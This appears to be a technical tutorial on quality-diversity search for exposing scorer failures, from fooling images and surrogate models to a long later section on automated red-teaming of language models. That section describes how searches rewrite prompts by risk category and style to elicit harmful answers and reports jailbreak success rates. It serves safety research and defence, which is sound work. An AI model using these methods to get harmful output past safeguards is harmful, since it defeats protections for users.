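A cell's colour shows the worst case found there, so one bad kitchen among thousands of harmless ones makes the cell look dangerous. To estimate how often the system fails, the developer has to sample ordinary scenarios whose measures fall in that cell and test them separately.

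Some cells contain failures by definition. In Overcooked, the team has two soups to deliver. If the robot delivers exactly one more or one fewer than the human, the team has delivered only one, so the game is incomplete. Finding failures in these cells therefore doesn't explain why the robot failed. Using this difference as a measure is a mild form of the mistake of using the objective as a measure.

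Empty cells are the easiest to misread, because they can look safe on a map of failures. A cell can be empty because of the limits of the generator or the search, or because of the repair step. In Overcooked, the repair step allowed at most two pots and two of each kind of dispenser to keep planning fast, so the search could never find a failure that needs three pots. A filled cell with a small gap is better evidence of safety, especially if the search tried many scenarios there. Developers should therefore give empty cells their own colour and record how many candidates landed in each filled cell.

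## Checking the scores and using the archive for training

An archive keeps the highest-scoring output in each cell, even if that score is wrong, so an imperfect scorer usually makes the recorded QD-score too high. Checking the elites after the search shows how much of the score is real. This check matters even more if the archive will be used as training data.

### Why each cell selects for overestimates

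An output's recorded score is its true quality plus the scorer's error. Even if the errors average zero over all outputs, they average more than zero among the elites. If all the candidates in a cell are equally good, the elite is the one with the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest averages 0.15 among 10 candidates and 0.25 among 100.

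When true quality varies too, the winner's lead over the average candidate is partly quality and partly error. If both are normal and independent, the average share of the lead that comes from error is

σₑ² / (σₑ² + σ_q²),

where σₑ and σ_q are the standard deviations of the error and the quality. Suppose 100 candidates have an average quality of 0.5, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The winner's recorded score will average about 0.85, but its true quality will average only 0.68. If a better scorer halves σₑ, the winner's recorded score falls to 0.78 and its true quality rises to 0.72. A better scorer can thus produce a better archive with a lower QD-score.

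A quality-diversity search makes this selection in every cell of the archive, rather than once as in a search for one optimum, and the overestimates add up in the QD-score. An adaptive search may do worse than these figures, because emitters move towards candidates with mistakenly high scores and then propose more like them.

Even a low rate of errors in the measures can inflate coverage. Suppose a search evaluates 100,000 outputs on a grid of 100 cells, and errors in the measures put 1% of them in random cells. Each cell then receives about ten misplaced outputs. These hardly matter in a cell with 2,000 correctly placed outputs, but a cell that the generator can't reach will be filled by the highest-scoring misplaced output.

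### Images that fooled a classifier

MAP-Elites produced an example of these errors soon after its invention. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave it one cell for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The objective was how confident AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, was that an image belonged to the cell's class. AlexNet scored each new image for every class, and the image replaced the elite in each cell where it scored higher, so one image could hold several cells.

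Nguyen and colleagues evolved two encodings of images rather than searching the latent space of a trained generator. The direct encoding listed three colour values for each of 256 × 256 pixels. The indirect one was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. CPPNs tend to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with CPPNs by choosing which images would reproduce, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped their search would produce recognizable images too.

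Instead, it produced static and abstract patterns that AlexNet classified with high confidence. With CPPNs, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. The median for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly was 86.7%, so confidence could not distinguish the evolved images from real ones. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, but it exceeded 99% in 45 classes. A classifier of handwritten digits was easier to fool. Both encodings produced unrecognizable images that it labelled with 99.99% confidence, and the direct encoding did so in fewer than 50 generations.

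Many of the CPPN images contained some feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, which suggests that it added up local features and made little use of the overall shape. Some images resembled their class once a viewer knew its name. The paper reports no ratings by independent viewers, so it is uncertain how many were unrecognizable.

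Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only has to learn the boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the region that real examples occupy. Searching through a trained generator avoids much of this extra space but not all of it, as the artefacts in the CLIP-scored face searches show.

The number of filled cells was a poor measure of how many distinct weaknesses the classifier had. Within one run, similar images often filled the cells of related classes, such as three kinds of lizard. Different runs found different patterns for the same classes, so a single archive also missed ways to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time did not change their results.

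### Second opinions and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues also showed the CPPN images to a second network with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights:

| | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Second network chose the same class | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Both chose the same class with over 99% confidence | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Original network was more confident, among images with the same class | 96.6% | 92.2% |

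The last row is direct evidence of selection for overestimates, because the two networks are interchangeable and, without selection, each should be the more confident one about half the time. The first two rows show that the networks share some errors, which this check would miss. A network that differs more provides a stricter check. For example, AlexNet agreed with the class of only 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture.

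Using several scorers during the search helps less than checking the results with a separate one. When the objective was the average confidence of three networks with different architectures, evolution still exceeded 90% confidence in 231 classes after 4,000 generations, and the median confidence was 65.2%. The search can optimize against any scorer it uses, including an average, so an independent check needs a scorer that the search doesn't use.

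Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. For digits, they repeated evolution and retraining until they had 15 networks, and new images evolved to fool the last network still received a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had learned to detect images made by CPPNs, and this may not help against other kinds of fooling images.

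### The same search as a source of ideas

The same researchers put this search to a more constructive use in their companion paper, *Innovation Engines* (2015), which combines evolution with a deep network to automate the kind of discovery that people made in Picbreeder. According to Jónsson and colleagues, the first versions again used class labels to define the cells and classification confidence as the objective. The longer-term aim was a system that needs no labelled data or specialist knowledge.

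High confidence in an unrecognizable image is an error in the fooling study, but an Innovation Engine uses high confidence as a sign of an interesting result. You can't tell from the archive which interpretation is right for a given image. An image can have value as art without resembling the class the classifier assigned to it. Nguyen and colleagues submitted some of their fooling images to a juried student art show, which accepted 35.5% of entries, and the images won an award.

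More capable models may make better judges. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's human users with large vision-language models. It names the Innovation Engine as its closest predecessor and reports a large improvement in the quality and interest of the images.

### When a language model is the judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* applies MAP-Elites to opinion pieces and short stories. A language model writes each new text using a few stored texts as examples. Another model answers a yes-or-no question about the new text's quality or relevance, and the probability of "yes" determines the score. This second model also supplies the measures.

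According to the model judge, this search had a significantly higher QD-score than every alternative. The researchers then gave texts from different cells to six readers, who were co-authors or colleagues and did not know which method had produced each text. Two readers rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as romance or horror. The human QD-score is the sum of the average ratings for the categories that readers found in a set.

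| Method | Human QD-score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

The large advantage over repeated sampling in the judge's scores nearly disappeared when people did the scoring. Each row covers only 15 texts, which is too few to rank the first two methods, but the drop in the advantage is clear.

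Human ratings generally rose with the judge's scores, but not among texts that the judge scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect scorer exploitation, in which some phrasings score highly with the judge but not with people. The narrow range of these scores would also weaken any correlation. In either case, the judge can't rank the texts it scores highest, which are the ones an archive selects.

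The judge was more reliable about categories. It agreed with an individual reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the judge agreed with them 82% of the time, or 95% excluding texts they had called neutral.

A simpler scorer was much easier to exploit than the language model judge. Another version of the search scored each text by the similarity between its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the embedding of a short description. The highest-scoring texts nearly repeated the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Across four pairs of runs, human ratings averaged 1.9 with this scorer and 3.2 with the language model judge.

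The researchers propose scoring with several models, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. The three-network test on fooling images suggests this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Surrogate models, where the truth can be computed

Only people can judge how wrong the scorer is about photographs and stories. Surrogate models, which are networks that quickly predict the result of a slow simulation, can be tested more precisely, because running the simulation shows the error in each prediction.

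Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, used a surrogate to search for decks of 30 cards. A true evaluation takes 200 simulated games because the result of a single game is mostly chance. The method has an inner loop that uses predictions and an outer loop that uses real games:

1. Evaluate some random decks in the simulator, and train a network to predict the score and measures from the list of cards.
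2. Start an empty surrogate archive and fill it by running MAP-Elites on the network's predictions.
3. Evaluate the elites of the surrogate archive in the simulator.
4. Add them to a separate ground-truth archive according to their true scores and measures, and add the results to the training data.
5. Retrain the network and return to step 2.

Early on, the network badly overrates many of the elites in step 3. These decks are useful because retraining the network on their true scores corrects those errors. If the network is trained once and then fixed, the search keeps exploiting the same errors. The table shows averages over five runs. The fixed network was trained on 10,000 random decks.

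| Method | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 14.4% | 137 |
| Fixed network | 21.6% | 195 |
| Retrained linear model | 27.9% | 276 |
| Retrained network | 31.9% | 339 |

Even a retrained linear model beat the fixed deep network, so in this test correcting the errors mattered more than having a powerful model. A frozen network from a complete earlier run did better still, though it drew on all of that run's evaluations. Random decks are poor training data because they rarely resemble the decks a search will find.

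In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (DSAGE), Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) extended the method to levels for game-playing agents. In one test, they searched the 32 latent variables of a Mario generator with CMA-ME, using the number of sky tiles and how often the agent jumped as measures. In the other, they searched the walls of a maze directly with MAP-Elites.

DSAGE changes the network so that it first predicts how often the agent will visit each tile, then uses this map to predict the score and measures. It also reduces the number of true evaluations by dividing the surrogate archive's grid into blocks (5 × 5 cells for Mario) and evaluating one random elite from each.

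### How far the predicted archives were from the truth

Both groups took the network from a finished run, filled a surrogate archive with its predictions, and evaluated the elites in the simulator. Distances in the table count steps along both axes of the grid. The grids differ in size, so distances cannot be compared between columns.

| | Hearthstone | Maze | Mario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites that landed in the predicted cell | 3% | 0.06% | 2.0% |
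| Average distance from the predicted cell | 2.45 | 53.8 | 14.2 |
| True cells filled per 100 elites | 44 | 47 | 41 |
| The same after thinning | not tested | 97 | 94 |

Almost no elite belonged in the cell where the network had put it. More than half were also redundant, because several elites from different predicted cells landed in the same true cell. Trusting the predictions would have overstated coverage more than twofold, even after a full run of corrections to the network. An archive that gets its measures from CLIP or a language model could have the same fault, but there is no simulator to check it against.

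Thinning helps because neighbouring elites are the most likely to end up in the same cell. It also leaves more of the simulation budget for retraining. The maze searches had about 220 rounds of retraining with thinning and six or seven without it.

These extra rounds improved the predictions. In Mario, the average error in the fraction of a level completed was 0.10 with DSAGE and 0.20 with a basic version that had neither change. In the maze, the error in the score fell from 0.18 to 0.03. Path length remained hard to predict, with an average error of 97 steps on a scale of 648, down from 158. Training the network for longer between rounds was no substitute for new data about its mistakes. In Mario, longer training lowered the QD-score of an unthinned version from 2,045 to 1,680, while full DSAGE reached 4,362.

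A surrogate can also make a search worse. In Mario, the basic version had a significantly lower QD-score than CMA-ME, which uses no surrogate. CMA-ME took 5,760 evaluations to reach the QD-score that the basic version reached after 10,000, and DSAGE took 2,464. Nikolaidis adds that emptying the surrogate archive after every round is important. As the network changes, each new surrogate archive reaches different true cells, and together the archives cover the space densely.

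Retraining worked better here than on the digit classifiers. One likely reason is that the simulator gave the correct score for every elite, while the digit classifiers learned only that certain images belonged in a "fooling" class.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure applies these lessons to an archive whose scorer or measures may be wrong.

1. **Keep a second scorer out of the search.** It should differ from the first in both architecture and training data, and the user shouldn't use it to tune settings or decide when to stop. After the search, score all the elites with it, along with a few hundred random outputs. If it gives lower scores to both groups, it may just be stricter. If it lowers the elites' scores much more, the search has probably exploited the first scorer.
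2. **Sample elites by cell.** Divide the grid into regions, and draw the same number of elites from each.
3. **Find the true values for the sample.** Run the full simulation if there is one. Otherwise, ask at least two people to rate each output and place it on the measures, without showing them its score or cell.
4. **Repeat noisy evaluations.** Evaluate each elite several times with new random seeds, and leave out the original score, since that is the one selection has inflated.
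5. **Compute a corrected QD-score.** For each region, multiply the number of filled cells by the share of sampled elites that are valid and in the right cell, then by the average true score of those elites. Add up the regions.

The noise in step 4 can be large. Suppose an agent's score for a level varies between plays with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 100 equally good levels compete for a cell. The winner's score will be too high by about 0.50 if each level is played once, 0.22 if scores are averaged over five plays, and 0.07 if they are averaged over fifty. Bhatt and colleagues averaged five plays in Mario and fifty in the maze. Using few plays during the search and many for the final elites takes less computation than using many throughout. Repeated scoring doesn't help when a learned scorer makes the same mistake every time.

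Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers. An image search has filled 85 of 100 cells, and people have checked ten elites from each of three regions:

| Region | Cells | Filled | Average recorded score | Valid and in the right cell | Their average true score | Recorded QD-score | Corrected QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 40 | 40 | 0.90 | 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 36 | 40 × 1.0 × 0.80 = 32 |
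| Middle | 30 | 25 | 0.88 | 8 of 10 | 0.70 | 22 | 25 × 0.8 × 0.70 = 14 |
| Edge | 30 | 20 | 0.85 | 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 17 | 20 × 0.4 × 0.50 = 4 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | | | | 75 | 50 |

Only about 68 cells (40 + 20 + 8 across the three regions) hold a proper output, so the QD-score falls from 75 to 50 and coverage from 85% to 68%. The recorded scores are nearly the same in all three regions, so they don't show that the edge is so much worse.

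The correction is approximate. With four good elites out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share at the edge runs from about 12% to 74%, so it is worth sampling more elites there. The calculation also counts a misplaced output as worthless, although it might fill an empty cell elsewhere. If it is practical to run the true evaluation on every elite, it is better to rebuild the archive from the true values, as Zhang and colleagues did.

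A user comparing two algorithms should correct both archives, because the stronger optimizer may just be better at finding the scorer's errors. If so, its lead will shrink after the correction.

Storing several high-scoring candidates per cell also helps, because an overrated output may have displaced a better one that an archive of elites alone can't recover. The second scorer can choose among the stored candidates, but the user then needs a third check for the final scores, because picking the candidates the second scorer rates highest inflates its results too.

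### Using an archive as training data

If a generator underrepresents some groups, random samples from it make an unbalanced training set. Training on an archive instead can correct this, because the archive has cells set aside for rare combinations. Chang and colleagues, whose face search used opposed text prompts as measures, call this method Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling.

The first test used coloured shapes. A classifier had to tell triangles from squares, but up to 98% of its training examples were red triangles or blue squares, so it could succeed by using colour. The generator, a variational autoencoder with six latent variables, was trained on the most biased version of the data. A quality-diversity search still found many blue triangles and red squares in its latent space. Further training on these images improved the classifier's accuracy on a balanced test by up to about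 27%, with the largest gains where the original bias was strongest.

In this experiment, the measure based on CLIP's description of the shape also supplied the training label. A square that CLIP misclassified as a triangle would therefore have entered the training set with the wrong label.

Chang and colleagues used CMA-MAEGA on StyleGAN2 to generate faces. The objective rewarded similarity to "A detailed photo of an individual with diverse features" and penalized similarity to a description of a fake or discoloured photo. It also penalized latent vectors far from the usual range and images that resembled recent ones. Three runs produced 50,000 faces in about 17 hours on one graphics card.

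Training a face recognition system requires several pictures of each person, but an archive contains single images. Chang and colleagues therefore grouped faces with similar latent vectors and treated each group, which had two faces on average, as one person. They then made nine versions of every face by changing its latent vector to turn the head or alter the expression. They trained a recognition network first on these images and then on real photographs.

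The table shows its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, on a test set with separate groups of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. CASIA is a set of real photographs, mostly of light-skinned people, and BUPT is a larger and more balanced set.

| Synthetic images used first | Dark skin, CASIA | Light skin, CASIA | Dark skin, BUPT | Light skin, BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.08% | 94.05% | 96.22% | 97.58% |
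| 50,000 random faces | 88.69% | 94.67% | 96.17% | 97.82% |
| 50,000 faces from the search | 88.94% | 94.62% | 96.32% | 97.80% |

With CASIA, accuracy for dark-skinned people rose by 0.86 percentage points. Random faces account for 0.61 points of that, and the search added the other 0.25, about twice the standard error of the difference. The gap between the two groups shrank slightly, from 5.97 to 5.68 points. Switching the real photographs from CASIA to BUPT raised accuracy for dark-skinned people far more, by eight points, though BUPT is also several times larger.

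With BUPT, the effects were even smaller, and the gap between the groups was narrowest without any synthetic images. Adding synthetic images did not reduce overall accuracy. After training on CASIA, average accuracy on five other face recognition tests was 94.52% with no synthetic images, 94.89% with random ones and 94.92% with those from the search.

The shape experiment shows that the method can work well when a classifier relies on one known shortcut and the generator can produce the missing combinations. The evidence for face recognition is weaker. The test set's skin-tone groups are approximate, because Chang and colleagues reinterpreted racial labels that a commercial program had assigned.

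The image preparation probably limited the gains too. Two faces with similar latent vectors may not look like the same person. Changing a latent vector to turn the head or alter the expression also made one face look younger and gave another denser facial hair. If such changes were more common for one group than another, they could introduce a new bias.

An even spread over the measures suits a system that should work equally well for everyone, but not a task where the training data should match the proportions in a population. Before training on an archive, the user should remove or relabel elites that fail the checks, starting with the sparse cells, because wrong images there have the most weight in the new training set.

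## Applying the method to language-model red-teaming

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it give harmful answers, so that its developers can fix the problem. MAP-Elites can do this with few changes because its archive works the same way whatever the cells hold.

| Part | Latent space search | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a cell | a latent vector | a prompt |
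| New candidate | a stored vector plus random noise | a stored prompt that a language model has rewritten |
| Measures | properties of the output, such as the number of enemies | risk category (the kind of harm) and style (how the prompt is phrased) |
| Scorer | a program, simulator or learned model | a judge model, which rates the target's answers |
| Replacement rule | the better candidate keeps the cell | the same |

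### What text search loses and gains

CMA-ME can't adapt its covariance matrix when the search rewrites prompts as plain text, because the difference between a prompt and its rewrite isn't a vector. A program therefore can't average several successful rewrites or take a slightly longer step in the same direction. The line operator and the gradient methods don't work on plain text for the same reason.

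The search can target a chosen cell because a user can ask a language model to rewrite a prompt to fit a particular category and style.

A diffusion language model might provide the latent space that the method needs, because it turns random noise into text. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses such a model to give prompts a Gaussian latent space. CMA-ME could in principle search a space like this if small steps in it usually make small changes to the text.

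### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply quality-diversity search to this problem. Their archive had ten risk categories and ten styles, or 100 cells. Each iteration works like this:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts score low.
2. Ask the mutator, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, to rewrite the prompt for the cell's risk category and then for its style.
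3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model.
5. Ask the judge, another copy of Llama 2 70B, whether the new answer is more harmful than the answer to the cell's current prompt. Repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, take a majority vote, and keep the winning prompt.

A run had 2,000 iterations, usually with 16 prompts each, so the mutator wrote about 32,000 candidates for 100 cells.

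The judge compares answers instead of giving them numerical scores because a prompt that reached the maximum score could never be replaced. Samvelyan and colleagues reported the attack success rate, the share of archived prompts that lead to unsafe answers. They measured it with two classifiers: GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text. They used neither to choose which prompts stayed in the archive, although Llama Guard's scores determined which cells step 1 favoured.

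With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate was about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Two simpler searches did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. The second comparison supports the idea that a solution for one cell is a useful starting point for another.

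Removing the similarity filter in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused effective prompts across many cells. The more repetitive archive looks better if judged only by coverage and success rate.

The search files a new prompt under the cell for the style the mutator was asked to produce, without checking that the prompt has that style. This avoids a classifier's errors but makes full coverage almost automatic.

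The prompts also worked on models that the search had not targeted. A prompt counted as successful if any of four answers was unsafe. The average success rate over 16 pairs of models was 46%, ranging from 1% for Mistral's prompts on Llama 2 to 93% for Vicuna's prompts on Mistral.

### Fine-tuning on what the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues then used archives as training data. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B and fine-tuned the model on the 1,200 prompts from 12 of them, each paired with a safe refusal written by a larger Llama 2 model. After fine-tuning, prompts from the other three archives succeeded 0.3% of the time, down from 92%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

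The held-out prompts came from the same mutator, categories and styles as the training prompts, so they were an easy test. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, failures were harder to find than before fine-tuning, but the search still reached a success rate of 39%.

They expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to help. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) go further in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, keeping an archive for each side of a contest and evolving the sides in turn. They point out that earlier searches, including one for prompts against a language model, keep one side fixed. They tested their method on two games and a wrestling match between simulated robots, but not on language models.

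Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether the diversity of the training prompts mattered. Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, using a model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution. Training the model on attacks from a MAP-Elites archive repaired it no better than training it on random attacks or on only the strongest ones. However, all the successful attacks belonged to one family, so the model had little extra to learn from a diverse set.

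### Training the attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train the models that write the prompts, whereas Rainbow Teaming improves only the prompts. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. The styles are divided among four attacker models, all based on the small language model GPT-2. Every 400 training steps, the program assigns each attacker the styles it produces most often.

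In each step, the program names a cell and an attacker writes a prompt for it. The reward is the expected value of

p(category) × p(style) × harm,

where the first two factors are the probabilities, according to judge models, that the answer and the prompt belong in the named cell. If the harm score is 0.9 and these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. An attacker therefore gains little from a harmful answer that belongs in another cell. A MAP-Elites archive that holds several prompts per cell stores examples for further training.

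The table gives coverage and QD-score (maximum 154) on three target models. Ruby Teaming is a successor to Rainbow Teaming that stores past successes. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, gives reward only for harm. GFlowNets trains an attacker to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, which preserves more variety.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
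|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Fine-tuning with named cells, no reinforcement learning | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming's lead over GFlowNets comes from higher coverage. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives average harm scores of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for GFlowNets. Higher coverage is expected, because neither GFlowNets nor REINFORCE was rewarded for reaching particular cells. Naming the cells during fine-tuning was enough to give at least as much coverage as GFlowNets.

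Rainbow Teaming filled far fewer cells here than in its own archive. One likely reason is that judge models now assigned each prompt to a cell. The larger grid and different starting prompts may also have contributed.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on three smaller targets. Keeping training examples in an archive improved coverage and QD-score over an ordinary memory, and rewarding the named cell improved them further. The full method, which also reassigns styles, did best. The number of attackers had less effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the QD-score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

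### Maps and niches in 2026

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous measures to map where a model fails. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 for how indirect it is and how much authority its writer claims, and the archive divides these ratings into a 25 × 25 grid. Two judge models score the answers for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score counts. One mutation in ten blends the embeddings of two prompts and decodes the result into text. This brings back a little of the continuous search, but the program doesn't learn which directions help, and the experiments don't test this kind of mutation separately.

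Every method had 15,000 queries. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine prompts towards one goal, and TAP explores several refinements at once. A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, coverage | Llama-3-8B, failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B, coverage | GPT-OSS-20B, failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
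| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| Random prompts | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |

PAIR filled many more cells than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B, but MAP-Elites found twice as many failing cells. The paper also reports that a fifth method, GCG, found 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B. But GCG's reported coverage of 7.2% is only 45 cells, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72.3% of the cells, and none of them counted as failing. Munshi and colleagues take this as evidence of strong alignment. But every method they ran on this model, even random prompting, peaked at exactly 0.50, which could also result from how the program combines the two judges' scores.

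The maps can vary a lot between runs. In three shorter runs on Llama 4 Maverick, coverage averaged 24.3% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A region may therefore be empty only because one search missed it. Neighbouring failures may have different causes, because the map records how prompts are phrased, not why the model fails.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with groups that form during the search. One version groups prompts whose embeddings are close, and another groups prompts that a model predicts imply each other. The search draws parents from these groups, so it keeps several lines of prompts going. Shelar and Desell ran each configuration ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

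With the same clustering method, both versions reached a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without groups. But the embedding version had a median of 55 groups, while the other had two. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the embedding version's 21 group leaders covered 20 topics, while the other version had 70 ungrouped prompts on seven topics, 34 of which traced back to one starting prompt. Across the experiment, the number of groups did not reliably indicate diversity, and in every configuration the 50 best prompts became more alike as scores rose.

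*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents that use tools, with risk category and attack style as the measures. It states that coverage is not a definitive indicator of diversity, and it separately compares the 64 prompts in the final archive by wording and meaning, as well as the agents' actions.

### How far to trust the judge

These results all depend on models or rules that decide whether an answer is harmful. Samvelyan and colleagues checked their two classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, against labels that four of the researchers gave to 100 answers from several archives. The researchers labelled 70% of the answers unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with a researcher 81% of the time, nearly as often as two researchers agreed with each other (83%). Two raters who each labelled 70% of answers unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time,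 so the agreement is useful but moderate.

The judge and humans disagreed more often when the judge had guided the search. In a test on cybersecurity, the search filled archives with prompts that the judge always counted as successful. Human experts confirmed 94% and 92% of them for the two smaller target models and 80% for each of the two larger ones. The two larger models also served as the judge, which might have made their answers harder to assess, but two cases are too few to tell.

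Samvelyan and colleagues also tried using Llama Guard's score directly as the objective. This gave a higher success rate than pairwise comparison when measured by Llama Guard but a lower one when measured by GPT-4, a clear case of the search exploiting its scorer. The archive also stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum.

Even without such exploitation, success rates depend heavily on the classifier. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 behaviours and PAIR, using the same mutator, elicited 11, according to Llama Guard. With the benchmark's own classifier, the counts were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming came first under both, but its count was about six times higher with Llama Guard. The two main classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, also diverged when Llama 2-chat had an instruction that stressed safety, giving success rates of 51% and 74%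 respectively. Without the instruction, the rates were three points apart.

Wang and colleagues checked their style labels with a model not used in the search. Their method's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained higher than those of REINFORCE and GFlowNets on all three targets. But they kept the original harm scores, which came from Llama Guard 3, the same model that supplied the training reward. The test therefore could not detect answers that only Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. Munshi and colleagues used two judges but did not check their ratings against human ratings.

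Simple scoring rules also make mistakes. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a list of refusal phrases to score answers, then checked a sample of 50 by hand and found that about 12% were misclassified. Most of the errors were ambiguous answers counted as refusals, so the rule was more likely to miss a failure than to report a false one.

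Comparing the target with a stronger model can help when questions have correct answers. For trivia, Samvelyan and colleagues gave a question full marks only if Llama 2-chat 70B answered it better than the 7B target, a method similar to using the performance gap in Overcooked. The comparison helps less with harmful requests, because a baseline can almost always refuse them and someone still has to decide whether the target's answer would do harm.

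## Comparing the search with single-objective evolution

Quality-diversity search and repeated single-objective runs can both find several weaknesses in a scorer. Which finds more for the same number of evaluations depends mainly on whether the measures separate the causes of failure and whether the single-objective runs avoid finding the same weakness again. None of the experiments discussed here tests this directly. Such a test would run both kinds of search over one generator's latent space, against one learned scorer, and count the separate causes of the errors each finds.

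### Why coverage cannot settle the question

Comparing algorithms by coverage favours quality-diversity search, because it is designed to fill cells and single-objective search is not. On the Mario tile grid, CMA-ES filled fewer cells than even random sampling. Counting only the cells that contain failures has the same bias.

Failures in different cells can also have the same cause. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, searched for starting conditions that make trained agents fail. One agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, and the measures were where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. With 5,000 tests per method, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, but the final states of its failures were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched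 down in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. The evidence is only suggestive, because they measured closeness by the distance to the three nearest failures. That distance shrinks when more failures fill the same region, and MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing.

The opposite error happens when two causes fall in one cell. If a misleading texture gives one image a score of 0.95 and odd lighting gives another 0.90, the archive keeps only the image with the texture. If this happens in every cell, the archive shows one weakness although the search found two.

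Coverage is also a poor measure of how severe the worst remaining flaw is. Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing any share of the cells below 100% does not by itself guarantee that the worst remaining flaw is milder than the worst original one. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells of known severity, where they reduced the severity of every cell the search reached to almost zero. The worst remaining flaw had 95% of the original maximum severity with either 55% or 82% of the cells repaired, and 62% with 96% repaired.

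### One large error or many smaller ones

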